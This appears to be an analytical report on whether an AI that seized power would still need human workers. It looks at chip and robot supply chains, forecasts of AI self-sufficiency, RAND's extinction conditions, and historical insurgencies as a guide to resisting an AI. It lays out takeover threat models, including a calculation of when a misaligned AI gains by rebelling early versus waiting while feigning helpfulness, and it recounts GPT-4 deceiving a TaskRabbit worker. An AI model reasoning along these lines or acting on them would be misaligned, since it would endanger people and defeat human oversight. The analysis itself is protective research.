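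The chips would probably last longest. Meta blamed 220 of its interruptions on faulty chips or their memory. Even if all those faults had been permanent, about 9% of the chips would have failed per year, leaving 75% working after three years. By then a gas turbine on the site would have run for 26,000 hours, and manufacturers often recommend a first inspection after about 8,000. An abandoned data centre would therefore most likely stop running within a year or so, with most of its chips intact. The AI could start again there as soon as somebody fixed the power and cooling.

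### Chips, quartz and know-how

To last much longer, or to grow, an AI would need new hardware. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

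People do nearly all of this now, or supervise the machines that do. TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people. Most of the world's purest quartz, used to make crucibles for melting silicon, comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped work there for a couple of weeks in 2024.

Much of the knowledge needed to run chip factories has never been written down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in a 2026 debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that an AI might do better, because companies will probably have trained AIs on this know-how to profit from automating the work, and a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

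Chip workers could limit how far an AI grows, at least for now. But existing chips last for years, so a strike at TSMC would do very little to an AI causing a disaster this month.

### Robots in 2026

Most of today's robots would be little help to an AI whose workers had left. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts 5 million industrial robots (*Press Releases*, 2026), but a typical one does a fixed job in one place. The world's factories have 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about 66 people per robot. South Korea, the most automated country, has about nine people per robot.

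Humanoid robots matter more here because in principle they could use ladders, tools and door handles designed for people. Chinese companies make most of them. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) give slightly different counts, presumably because their definitions of a humanoid differ. Fortune (2026) reports 2025 figures from the research firm Omdia, and IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), in Chinese, updates Counterpoint's count to the end of September.

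| Robots | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 5 million | IFR |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | More than 600,000 | IFR |
| Professional service robots shipped in 2025 | Almost 250,000 | IFR |
| Humanoids shipped in 2025 | More than 13,000 | Fortune |
| Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | 19,100 or more than 22,000 | TechNode; Counterpoint Research |
| Humanoids shipped, January to September 2026 | More than 38,000 | IT Home |
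| Humanoids forecast for 2026 | 50,000 to 60,000 | Counterpoint Research; TechNode |
| Humanoids forecast for 2030 | 500,000 | TechNode |

Few of these humanoids do work an AI would need. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data collection, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, which fits Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes many robots that perform for an audience. In December, IT Home reported that factory and warehouse projects were still testing whether the idea works, and that most of the growth came from places like theme parks and shops.

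Humanoid robots' hands may be improving faster. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, says a spin-off has made more than 15,000 robot hands, including one that can feel across its whole surface, though this is the company's own claim (City News Service, *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, 2026). The IFR says humanoids must match human dexterity and productivity to fill gaps in the workforce (The Robot Report).

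### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether software or hardware is holding robots back. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks human hands are much better than any robot's, and that robots are too expensive and break too often. He gave the example of Starship's sidewalk robots, which were delivering lunches at an American university six years earlier. He had expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still weren't, although they needed no obvious technical breakthrough.

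Reliability matters because the number of robots working at any time is roughly the number made per year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If a million robots were made each year and each failed after a week, only about 19,000 would be working at once. Cotra and Lee both guess that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. An increase from 60,000 humanoids made in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 is growth of about 70% a year. If that continued and no robot ever broke, the total would pass 40 million in 2037. This is closer to Cotra's date than to Lee's, but it assumes that each robot can replace a person, which Lee doubts.

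Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, so he may already have some reason to shorten his estimate, though robots at theme parks are weak evidence of how soon robots could work in mines. Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoids and develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee thinks developing them could take decades.

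### RAND's four conditions

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, reached a similar conclusion in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asks whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for any scenario to be conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

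RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but couldn't rule out engineered pathogens or geoengineering. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would have to hunt down the survivors after most of the people who maintained its hardware had died.

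In all three scenarios, the AI would need:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could cause it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The last condition is the furthest from being met. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's judgement that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

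An AI's need for people protects them from extermination more than from being ruled. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical jobs. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory similarly objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control first and be in no hurry afterwards. People living under such an AI would have to decide whether to work for it.

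### Refusing to work

A small group of workers can sometimes bring down a government. In May 1974, Protestant workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Power-station workers cut electricity production, the British army couldn't run the stations without the technicians, and the government collapsed after two weeks. Paramilitaries also helped the strikers by intimidating people into staying at home.

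American air traffic controllers had much less success when they went on strike in August 1981. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who kept working handled well over half of flights. The authorities had prepared these substitutes in advance. An AI in 2026 would be closer to the British army's position in 1974, because it would have no substitutes to send into the power stations, though it would be closer to Reagan's if it had several million capable robots.

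A general strike would also hurt the strikers. Electricity workers who walked out would cut off hospitals and homes, and an AI in control of the grid would decide who got the remaining power. More selective refusals would do less harm. If technicians stopped repairing data centres and suppliers stopped sending parts, hospitals with paper records could carry on. But one data centre might host both the AI and the hospitals' software, and technicians might not know which servers the AI was using.

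### Paying, persuading and threatening

An AI might not need to recruit many people, because most of those it depended on would already be doing their jobs. An engineer who keeps a power station running for her town also keeps it running for the AI. The AI could pay people to do additional work, and if it controlled payments, it would have as much money as it wanted.

People already take jobs from software. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands, and far more people signed up than there were jobs. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers were helping the model, and the task was tiny. But people will also commit serious crimes for employers they have never met. Russian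 intelligence services have recruited people through the messaging app Telegram to commit arson in Europe, and some recruits apparently didn't know who was paying them.

Money would be a weaker incentive after an open seizure. Shops might stop accepting balances that an AI could create at will, and a government could declare them worthless. Workers would also know that an AI had taken over, so it would be harder to deceive them about whom they were helping, at least in a job that lasted months. The AI would then have to rely more on rationing food and electricity, which it could do even if people rejected its money.

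Experiments show that AI can change people's minds. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, and one side was more persuasive, that side was GPT-4 64% of the time. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

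Shifting someone's view of a policy is much easier than getting them to work for an AI that has seized their country's power grid. But the AI could talk to millions of people and concentrate on those who seemed sympathetic, including any already attached to it as a companion.

Threats have made people work on a large scale before. By 1944 about a quarter of the workers in Germany were foreigners, most of them forced to be there. But Germany had police and guards to make them work. An AI without robots would need human guards too, and they could refuse. It might manage without guards by watching workers through cameras and cutting off the power to any town that disobeyed. But if that town had a power station, the AI might lose staff it needed.

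### How few people would be enough?

An AI that needed forty million people would need only about one in 200 of the world's population, so it could fail to win over 99% of people and still have more than enough volunteers. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still outnumber them and command more resources. That argument is more about mental work than physical work, but AIs could make unskilled workers more useful by guiding them. Cotra imagines workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, if people were willing, but hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

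Volunteers would also have to be in the right places. Lee points out that if an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Suppose a spare part passes through 20 workplaces, and each has an independent 95% chance of finding enough willing staff. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A small minority can therefore delay a lot of production by refusing to work at bottlenecks, although an AI with time to prepare could build up stocks or find other suppliers.

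Cotra thinks that with millions of highly automated robots, an AI might need only thousands of people. Lee disagrees, because so many jobs have a last 1% that needs a person on the spot. If Cotra is right, most people would lose the power to strike well before AI was fully self-sufficient. The AI could bribe or threaten its few thousand collaborators individually. But its opponents would have fewer people to win back, and each one who changed sides would do the AI more harm.

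### Waiting until it no longer needs people

The strongest objection to relying on strikes is that a patient AI would wait until they no longer mattered. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a misaligned AI behaves helpfully while people build it a robot economy, then kills them only once the robots can run that economy without them.

Waiting has risks for the AI too. Its developers might discover its intentions, retrain it, or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. Let *p* be its chance of success if it rebels now, *q* its chance once it is self-sufficient, and *s* the chance each year that it survives with its goals unchanged. Waiting *T* years is better only if *s*ᵀ*q* is greater than *p*. If *s* is 80% and success after self-sufficiency is certain, the AI's chance of success is 33% if it waits five years, 11% if it waits ten, and about one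 in 70,000 if it waits Lee's fifty.

An AI with those odds might reasonably prefer to rebel early, despite the large risk. It would depend on the people it was fighting to repair its data centres, so if it won by killing or scattering them, it might shut down soon afterwards. An AI might still rebel early with only a small chance of success if waiting looked worse, and the attempt could cause enormous harm. It would have more reason to wait if it expected its successors to share its goals, because being replaced would then matter less.

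An AI that waited might not have to do much to become self-sufficient. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to automate their own work as fast as they can, because automation will be cheaper and quicker. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay this automation by more than a couple of years once AIs were capable enough. People could keep their leverage for longer by leaving some jobs in power supply and chip production to human workers, but companies that did so would probably fall behind competitors that automated them.

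Nobody seems to know how much leverage people have now. Cotra wants researchers to map every step of AI production, work out how many people the process still needs, and track how quickly that number falls. She also suggests watching for AIs that try to depend less on people, because that could be an early sign that one is preparing to act.

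## How did resistance fare after earlier conquests and occupations?

Conquered peoples have often fought on for decades after losing their capital, and a few kept their independence for centuries, though most lost in the end. The Spanish conquests in the Americas include some of the best-documented examples. Between 1519 and 1533, a few hundred Spaniards at a time, with steel weapons, horses and guns, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest states in the Americas. Ending the remaining resistance took much longer. In 1573 the Spanish crown told its officials to call this effort "pacification" instead of conquest. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that Spaniards habitually declared conquests complete long before they were.

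### Tenochtitlan and the last Maya kingdom

Hernán Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec island capital where Mexico City now stands, in November 1519 and soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. Holding the emperor did not give Cortés control of the city, whose people rose up the following June and drove the Spaniards out, killing hundreds of them. Cortés needed almost a year to return.

By then smallpox, which the Spaniards had brought, had killed Moctezuma's successor and a large share of the defenders. Cortés's army cut the city's aqueduct and blocked the canoes that carried in its food, and the city fell in August 1521 after a siege of about 80 days. Fewer than 1,000 of the besiegers were Spaniards. Tens of thousands came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that the Aztecs had been fighting for decades, and from towns tired of paying the Aztecs tribute. After the capital fell, few of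 the empire's former subjects wanted Aztec rule restored.

The Itza, a Maya people in the rainforest of what is now northern Guatemala, also had an island capital, Nojpetén. They had never belonged to the Aztec empire. Cortés passed through in 1525, but the Spaniards didn't take Nojpetén until March 1697, 176 years after Tenochtitlan fell.

The Maya had many small kingdoms and no emperor, so the Spaniards had to defeat or win over each kingdom in turn. Conquering Yucatán took them about two decades. When they forced the Maya there into new towns, where people were easier to tax and convert, many left for the forest. The Itza lived farther south, beyond the forest. Their region had no gold, so few Spaniards wanted to pay for an expedition there.

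In the 1690s Martín de Ursúa set out to open a road across the region. The Itza king, Kan Ekʼ, offered to submit, but rivals in his own kingdom refused. Ursúa's men assembled an oared warship on the lake shore and stormed the island in a morning. Many Itza fled, and the Spaniards at first controlled little beyond the island. Epidemics probably did more than soldiers to end the resistance. About a decade later, perhaps a tenth of the region's people remained.

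### An Inca state in the mountains

In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his half-brother. The next year they killed Atahualpa and took the capital, Cuzco, where many people had backed his half-brother and welcomed them. The Spaniards then crowned a young prince, Manco Inca, as their puppet.

Manco escaped in 1536 and besieged Cuzco with tens of thousands of men. Fewer than 200 Spaniards, with native allies, held the city. The siege failed after about ten months, partly because many of his soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in steep forested mountains north-west of Cuzco, and he and his sons ran a separate Inca state there until 1572.

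Horses had won battles for the Spaniards in open country but were nearly useless on Vilcabamba's narrow paths, and the Incas could cut the bridges. Manco's men also fought with captured Spanish horses and guns. But the civil wars that the Spaniards fought among themselves between 1537 and 1548 may have helped the Incas most. One Spanish faction murdered Pizarro in 1541. Manco gave refuge to some men from that faction, who later murdered him too, apparently hoping that the Spanish authorities would pardon them.

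Spain then tried to buy off Vilcabamba's rulers. One of Manco's sons, Sayri Túpac, accepted estates near Cuzco and left in 1557. Another, Titu Cusi, signed a treaty in 1566 and kept his state. He died in 1571. After Inca warriors killed a Spanish envoy, the viceroy sent about 250 Spaniards and perhaps 2,000 native allies, who found the capital burnt and empty. A small party under Martín García de Loyola chased the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, into the lowland forest and caught him. The viceroy had him beheaded in Cuzco. Loyola later became governor of Chile, where the Mapuche killed him in 1598.

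### Three centuries in Chile

The Mapuche of southern Chile lived in scattered groups with their own chiefs, who met to choose a war leader, the *toqui*, only when they had a war to fight. They had no capital city for the Spaniards to capture, and if the Spaniards killed a toqui, the chiefs could choose another.

The Mapuche leader Lautaro was a captive as a boy and worked as a stableman for Pedro de Valdivia, the Spaniard who began the conquest, where he learned how horses behave and tire. In December 1553 his men attacked in waves at a fort called Tucapel and killed Valdivia and all 50 or so Spaniards with him. The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557, but the Mapuche were using firearms by the end of 1558 and later had plenty of cavalry.

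Loyola died in an ambush with nearly all of his 50 Spanish soldiers. In the uprising that followed, the Mapuche destroyed or emptied seven Spanish towns, and the Biobío river became the frontier. Spain replaced its part-time soldiers with a standing army, paid for largely with Peruvian silver, but still made little progress. The Mapuche suffered epidemics and famine too, but they didn't all depend on one city's food and water. From the 1640s the two sides held regular peace conferences and traded cattle and cloth, with occasional wars in between.

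The independent republic of Chile conquered the Mapuche between 1861 and 1883, some 330 years after Tucapel. Its army had modern rifles, and telegraph lines and railways followed it south. The soldiers built lines of forts, burned crops and drove off herds, which left many Mapuche facing starvation. The government gave most of the land to settlers or sold it, and moved the Mapuche to small reservations.

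### Who did the conquering

In the campaigns that destroyed the Aztec empire and Vilcabamba, most of the soldiers on the Spanish side were Native Americans. They knew the country, carried the supplies and did much of the fighting. The enemy of the people of Tlaxcala was the Aztecs, and joining Cortés was a sensible way to beat them. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to think of themselves as "natives" with a common enemy.

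Some of Cortés's allies did well. Tlaxcala kept its own government and several tax privileges for most of the colonial period. Others regretted the alliance. In 1560 the council of Huejotzingo, another allied town, wrote to the Spanish king to complain that its tribute was now so heavy that the town might not survive. By then it was too late to change sides because no rival power remained.

The Aztec and Inca empires already had officials, roads and people accustomed to paying tribute, so a conqueror who replaced the ruler could take over much of the system. The Mapuche had no such system. However, disease killed far more of the defenders than of the Spaniards, which makes it difficult to generalise from any of these conquests. The Spaniards' success may owe as much to smallpox as to their allies.

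### Counting wars since 1800

Political scientists have used much larger samples to try to find out why weaker sides win. Lyall and Wilson studied insurgencies, long armed struggles in which a weaker side avoids decisive battle with whoever holds power, in *Rage against the Machines* (2009). Arreguín-Toft studied wars between very unequal opponents in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), an article he later expanded into a book of the same name (2005). Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND wrote *How Insurgencies End* (2010), and Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared armed and unarmed movements in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011).

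| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyall and Wilson | 286 guerrilla wars, 1800–2005, with at least 1,000 battle deaths each | Statistical model of whether the state won, drew or lost | States won about 80% before the First World War; since then great powers have won 40% and other states 33% |
| Arreguín-Toft | About 200 wars, 1800–2003, with one side roughly ten times as strong | Compared the two sides' strategies | The weaker side won 23% when both fought in the same way and 64% when they didn't |
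| Connable and Libicki | 89 modern insurgencies | Case studies and statistics | The median insurgency lasted ten years; losing a state sponsor usually meant defeat |
| Chenoweth and Stephan | 323 campaigns, 1900–2006 | Compared success rates | Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26% |

Lyall and Wilson's percentages count a draw, in which the state grants some of the rebels' demands, as a failure by the state to win. A state win rate of 33% therefore doesn't mean that rebels won the other 67%. In Djibouti in the 1990s, for example, an insurgent group got two cabinet seats but didn't take over, and that outcome counts against the state.

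### Why states began to lose

Lyall and Wilson argue that armies became less successful against insurgents because they came to rely on motor vehicles. Armies used to buy or seize food from the people around them. This was often brutal, but soldiers met local people constantly and learned their languages and who had quarrelled with whom. After the First World War, armies relied increasingly on tanks and trucks, whose fuel and spare parts had to come from home. They had fewer soldiers on foot and lived on isolated bases, so they had less contact with local people.

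Soldiers facing what Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation" can't tell insurgents from civilians, so they punish the wrong people. If civilians are as likely to be punished as insurgents, they lose little by joining the insurgency and may be safer.

One study ranked states' armed forces by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before each war. In wars after 1918, states in the most mechanised quarter (108 or fewer soldiers per vehicle) were about half as likely to win as those in the least mechanised quarter (at least 834). A foreign occupier was 59% less likely to win than a home government. A state whose opponents had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border was 87% less likely to win than one whose opponents had neither. These estimates are rough, and the margin of error on the last one extends to a 119% fall, which is impossible for a probability.

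Being a foreign occupier made no clear difference before 1918. Lyall and Wilson think this fits the idea that nationalism grew with mass literacy and decolonisation. They also found that high ground gave insurgents no advantage, which is surprising given Vilcabamba. But they measured terrain by altitude, so the low-lying rainforest where the Itza held out would have counted as easy ground.

The main weakness of Lyall and Wilson's study is that it measures a country's whole armed forces, which may be very different from the troops it sent to a particular war. Niel Smith and Nathan Toronto rejected mechanisation as the explanation in a 2010 reply, *It's All the Rage*. Much else changed after 1918, and a statistical model can control only for what somebody has measured. Lyall and Wilson admit that they have probably missed many nineteenth-century insurgencies, especially where the state wiped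 out the rebels and left few records. Adding those would make the fall in states' success look steeper.

### Strategy and will

Like Lyall and Wilson, Arreguín-Toft found that stronger sides lost more often over time. The stronger side won 88% of wars between 1800 and 1849, but only 49% between 1950 and 1999. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, so a side with a little over three times as many of both people and soldiers counts as ten times as strong. Some of his mismatches are therefore less extreme than they sound.

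He explains the outcomes by how the two sides fought. The stronger side could attack the enemy's army directly or use what he calls barbarism, deliberately harming civilians and prisoners to break resistance. The weaker side could defend directly or fight as guerrillas. An army seeking a decisive battle can't find one against guerrillas, so the war drags on and people at home lose patience. This implies that barbarism may defeat guerrillas, though he thinks it makes for a bad peace.

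The evidence for this is thinner than it looks from the percentages. According to the French Ministry of Defence's (2013) reading note on the book, only 22 wars had opposite strategies, and the weaker side won 14 of them. It won 35 of the 151 wars in which both sides fought the same way. So about seven in ten of the weaker side's victories came in wars that his theory predicted it would lose. If the weaker side had lost three more of the 22 wars with opposite strategies, it would have won only half of them.

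Lyall and Wilson object that he mixes guerrilla wars with conventional wars and urban revolts, that his tenfold threshold is arbitrary, and that he doesn't control for factors such as terrain or type of government. Armies also don't choose strategies at random. A weak side may turn to guerrilla warfare because it has mountains and friendly villagers, and then win because of the villagers rather than the strategy.

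Andrew Mack had proposed a different explanation in 1975. He argued that a weak side fights for its survival while a strong one usually doesn't, so the strong side's public or elite gives up first. The United States, for example, could survive losing in Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft replies that powerful states often convince themselves that their survival is at stake. Britain fought the Boers partly because it thought its empire depended on the sea route to India, and American presidents thought a defeat in Vietnam would topple one country after another. He also points out that Mack's theory can't explain why the strong lose more often than they used to. Both objections are fair, but neither refutes Mack's basic point, since the United States did eventually withdraw from Vietnam.

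### How 89 insurgencies ended

Connable and Libicki found that the longer an insurgency went on, the likelier the government was to win, although the relationship was weak. One reason might be that insurgents who can win tend to do so early. After a turning point in the government's favour, the violence typically took about another six years to die out.

Insurgents with a state sponsor won about two-thirds of the conflicts that had a clear winner. When the sponsor withdrew completely, as happened to the Greek communists in the late 1940s, they won only about a fifth. Refuge in another country also helped, but only if the host offered it willingly. As military officers had long believed, civilians' willingness to report insurgents usually reflected how well the government was doing. Insurgents who killed civilians indiscriminately tended to lose, while selective attacks on officials were associated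 with success.

Insurgents rarely won in middle-income, urban countries. Groups with a single chain of command did better than loose networks. The Mapuche resisted successfully without one, but they only had to avoid being governed, whereas most modern insurgents want to take over a government and run it.

The paper warns that these are correlations and cautions against using a ten-year median to predict a particular war. The link between losing a sponsor and losing the war may also run the other way, since a foreign government is more likely to abandon insurgents who are already losing. Lists of insurgencies also leave out rebellions that the police end in a week, so they probably make armed resistance look more promising than it is.

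### Refusing instead of fighting

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the success of nonviolent campaigns to the larger number of people who can join them. An elderly teacher can boycott or strike but is unlikely to take up arms. The average nonviolent campaign on their list had about 200,000 participants, compared with about 50,000 for the average violent one. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to change sides when crowds are large and mixed, because their own relatives may be among the protesters.

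Nonviolent campaigns had a large advantage over violent ones when they were trying to remove their own government, but only a slight one when they were resisting an occupation or seeking self-determination. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did.

Critics say the list is missing failures, because a peaceful movement that the police crush early leaves fewer traces than a rebellion. That could inflate the 53% success rate for nonviolent campaigns, but lowering it to 26% would take about 104 missing failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns on the list. Other critics say that many of the "nonviolent" campaigns weren't purely peaceful. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots often accompanied successful democratic uprisings. People may also take up arms mainly against governments that would shoot peaceful protesters,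 which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that success rates since 2010 had fallen to about a third for nonviolent campaigns and less than a tenth for violent ones.

In 1942 most of the 14,000 teachers in German-occupied Norway refused to join a Nazi-run union, and the authorities sent hundreds of them to camps in the Arctic. The others still refused, and after some months Vidkun Quisling's government gave up. But Germany mainly wanted Norway's coast and its shipping route for iron ore, and it kept both until 1945.

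In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect unpaid war reparations in coal. German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and their government printed money to pay them. France brought in its own railway staff and got some trains running. By September the German currency was worthless and the government called off the resistance. But the occupation had also cost France a lot, and the French accepted a more lenient settlement the next year and withdrew in 1925.

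Nazi Germany had fewer problems in France. In 1942 it had only about 3,000 German police there and relied on perhaps 100,000 French ones. By most estimates, France handed over at least a third of its output in 1943. French officials cooperated for reasons including fear and the belief that Germany had already won the war. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) uses this case, among others, to argue that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial country, because its people depend on wages and its government can easily collect what the conqueror demands.

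### Conditions in which the weaker side has done well

Four conditions recur when the weaker side succeeds, though some have mattered a great deal in one war and hardly at all in another. Whether they would hold against an AI is a separate question.

1. Most people support the resistance or at least keep quiet about it. This makes it hard to find the fighters without hurting everyone else. It isn't sufficient by itself. Lithuanian partisans fought Soviet rule from 1944 until about 1953 with much of the countryside on their side. The Soviet authorities deported families that might help them, and about 20,000 partisans died.

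2. The resistance has a refuge or an outside sponsor. The Algerians who fought France from 1954 had bases in Tunisia and Morocco. France fenced off the borders and largely defeated the fighters inside Algeria, but it couldn't destroy the army waiting outside.

3. The stronger side can afford to give up. France left Algeria in 1962 without having lost on the battlefield. In 1974 Portuguese officers who were tired of fighting in Africa overthrew their own government, and within two years Portugal's African colonies were independent. The Lithuanians faced an opponent that had no intention of leaving.

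4. The stronger side needs local people to cooperate. This helps most when they can refuse together and nobody else can do the work, as with the Norwegian teachers. The Spaniards wanted tribute and labour from the people they conquered, so they had some reason to bargain. Chile wanted the Mapuche's land for settlers and could do without the Mapuche.

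## Could an insurgency against an AI work?

The Mapuche stayed independent for three centuries without ever threatening to destroy Spain. They succeeded by their own standard, though they would have failed if their aim had been to drive the Spaniards out of South America. People fighting an AI would also have to decide what they were fighting for, and some aims are much harder to achieve than others.

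### Four ways to win

Destroying the AI is the hardest goal for an insurgency. Fighters would have to remove every copy, including copies on continents they couldn't reach. Insurgents have rarely had to do anything like this. The Algerians, for example, only had to make France leave.

Fighters could instead try to force a bargain in which the AI leaves people some rights or resources if they stop attacking it. They would need something the AI wanted, and the AI would need a reason to keep its word. The Inca ruler Titu Cusi got a treaty from Spain in 1566, but Spanish soldiers occupied his capital six years later.

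Keeping some territory free, as the Mapuche did, is easier because it only requires the AI to decide that the land isn't worth taking. Survival is the most modest aim. People might survive in hiding or under the AI's rule, so fighting helps only if the AI intends to kill them even if they don't fight.

These aims conflict. Andrew Mack thought strong states lose small wars because their own survival isn't at stake. An AI whose enemies intended to delete every copy of it would be fighting for its survival and would have little reason to stop. Fighters who wanted only a free region might get one, but the AI would then have years to build up its forces undisturbed.

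### The conditions in three cases

The four conditions in which weaker sides have done well come from wars between people. Whether they would hold against an AI depends on what it needs and how well armed it is. A *dependent* AI needs people to run its power stations and make its chips, so even if it had terrible weapons, using them widely would kill its own workforce. A *lightly armed* AI has enough robots to manage without people but few weapons. A *heavily armed* AI can also manage without people and could kill most of them.

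Popular support protects insurgents because their enemy can't tell them from their neighbours and harms itself by attacking the wrong people. An AI that depended on human workers would have this problem, since the people it attacked by mistake might include those who repair its transformers. A lightly armed AI might identify the fighters from phone and camera data but have too few machines to go after them. A heavily armed AI that wanted everyone dead wouldn't need to tell fighters from their neighbours.

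If the AI had taken over only some countries, the others could offer refuge and send supplies. A lightly armed AI would probably ignore regions with nothing it wanted, as the Spanish ignored the Itza for most of two centuries. Against a heavily armed AI, a refuge would have to be somewhere its weapons couldn't reach, such as a bunker or a submarine, and people could stay there only until their food ran out.

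An AI would be less likely than a government to lose the will to fight. It would have no voters, and its copies wouldn't mutiny as Portuguese officers did in 1974, at least if they all had the same goals. If the AI depended on human collaborators, they might mutiny. Any AI could still decide that holding a region took more resources than it was worth.

An AI needs people to cooperate only while it depends on them, and that might not be for long. The median insurgency in Connable and Libicki's study lasted ten years, and Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. A war would slow robot factories, so her estimate may be too short for a world in revolt. Even so, insurgents who planned on a long war of attrition could find partway through that the AI no longer needed the cooperation they were withholding.

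| Condition | Dependent AI | Lightly armed AI | Heavily armed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People shelter the fighters | Partly holds: punishing a town costs the AI workers, but it can reward informers with food and electricity | Partly holds: the AI may identify the fighters but can't chase them all | Fails: the AI can kill the fighters and their neighbours alike |
| Fighters have a refuge or a sponsor | Probably holds while some countries remain free | Holds where the AI has no use for the land | Mostly fails: few places are out of reach, and food there runs out |
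| The AI can afford to give up | Partly holds: it might make concessions to get work done, but not accept its own destruction | Holds for land it doesn't need | May hold, but the AI could end the war by killing its opponents |
| The AI needs people's cooperation | Holds until robots can replace them | Fails | Fails |
| Best plausible result | A bargain, or possibly the AI's destruction | Some free territory | Survival of scattered groups |

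In *The Sun is Setting* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), a short story by the retired American special forces officer Jeremiah Lumbaca, a town resists an AI that governs through people's data. Lumbaca takes the traditional parts of a resistance movement (an underground, a network of helpers, guerrillas and a shadow government) and moves most of their work onto computers. That seems a poor choice, since the AI would be strongest there. The rebels succeed partly because a maintenance worker lets them into one of the AI's machines. The plot therefore relies on the AI still needing human workers, although it has supposedly cut humans out of its system by then.

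### A hundred and sixty million guards

A lightly armed AI would struggle to field enough troops to control everybody. Estimates of how many troops an occupation needs usually start with the cases James Quinlivan collected in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). He argued that the number depends on the size of the population, and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas, because most troops spend their time protecting and checking ordinary residents. His figures include police.

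| Case | Security forces per 1,000 people | Same ratio for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after the Second World War | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 | 46 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 53 million |
| Malaya in 1952; Northern Ireland | About 20 | 160 million |

Quinlivan said that these cases illustrated his point but did not prove it. In a 2003 update he treated 20 per 1,000 as a general guide. In 2006 the U.S. Army and Marine Corps wrote in their counterinsurgency manual that this ratio is often considered the minimum, but warned that no fixed ratio guarantees success. Applied to the whole world, the rule would require 160 million counterinsurgents, about six times as many people as serve in all the world's armed forces.

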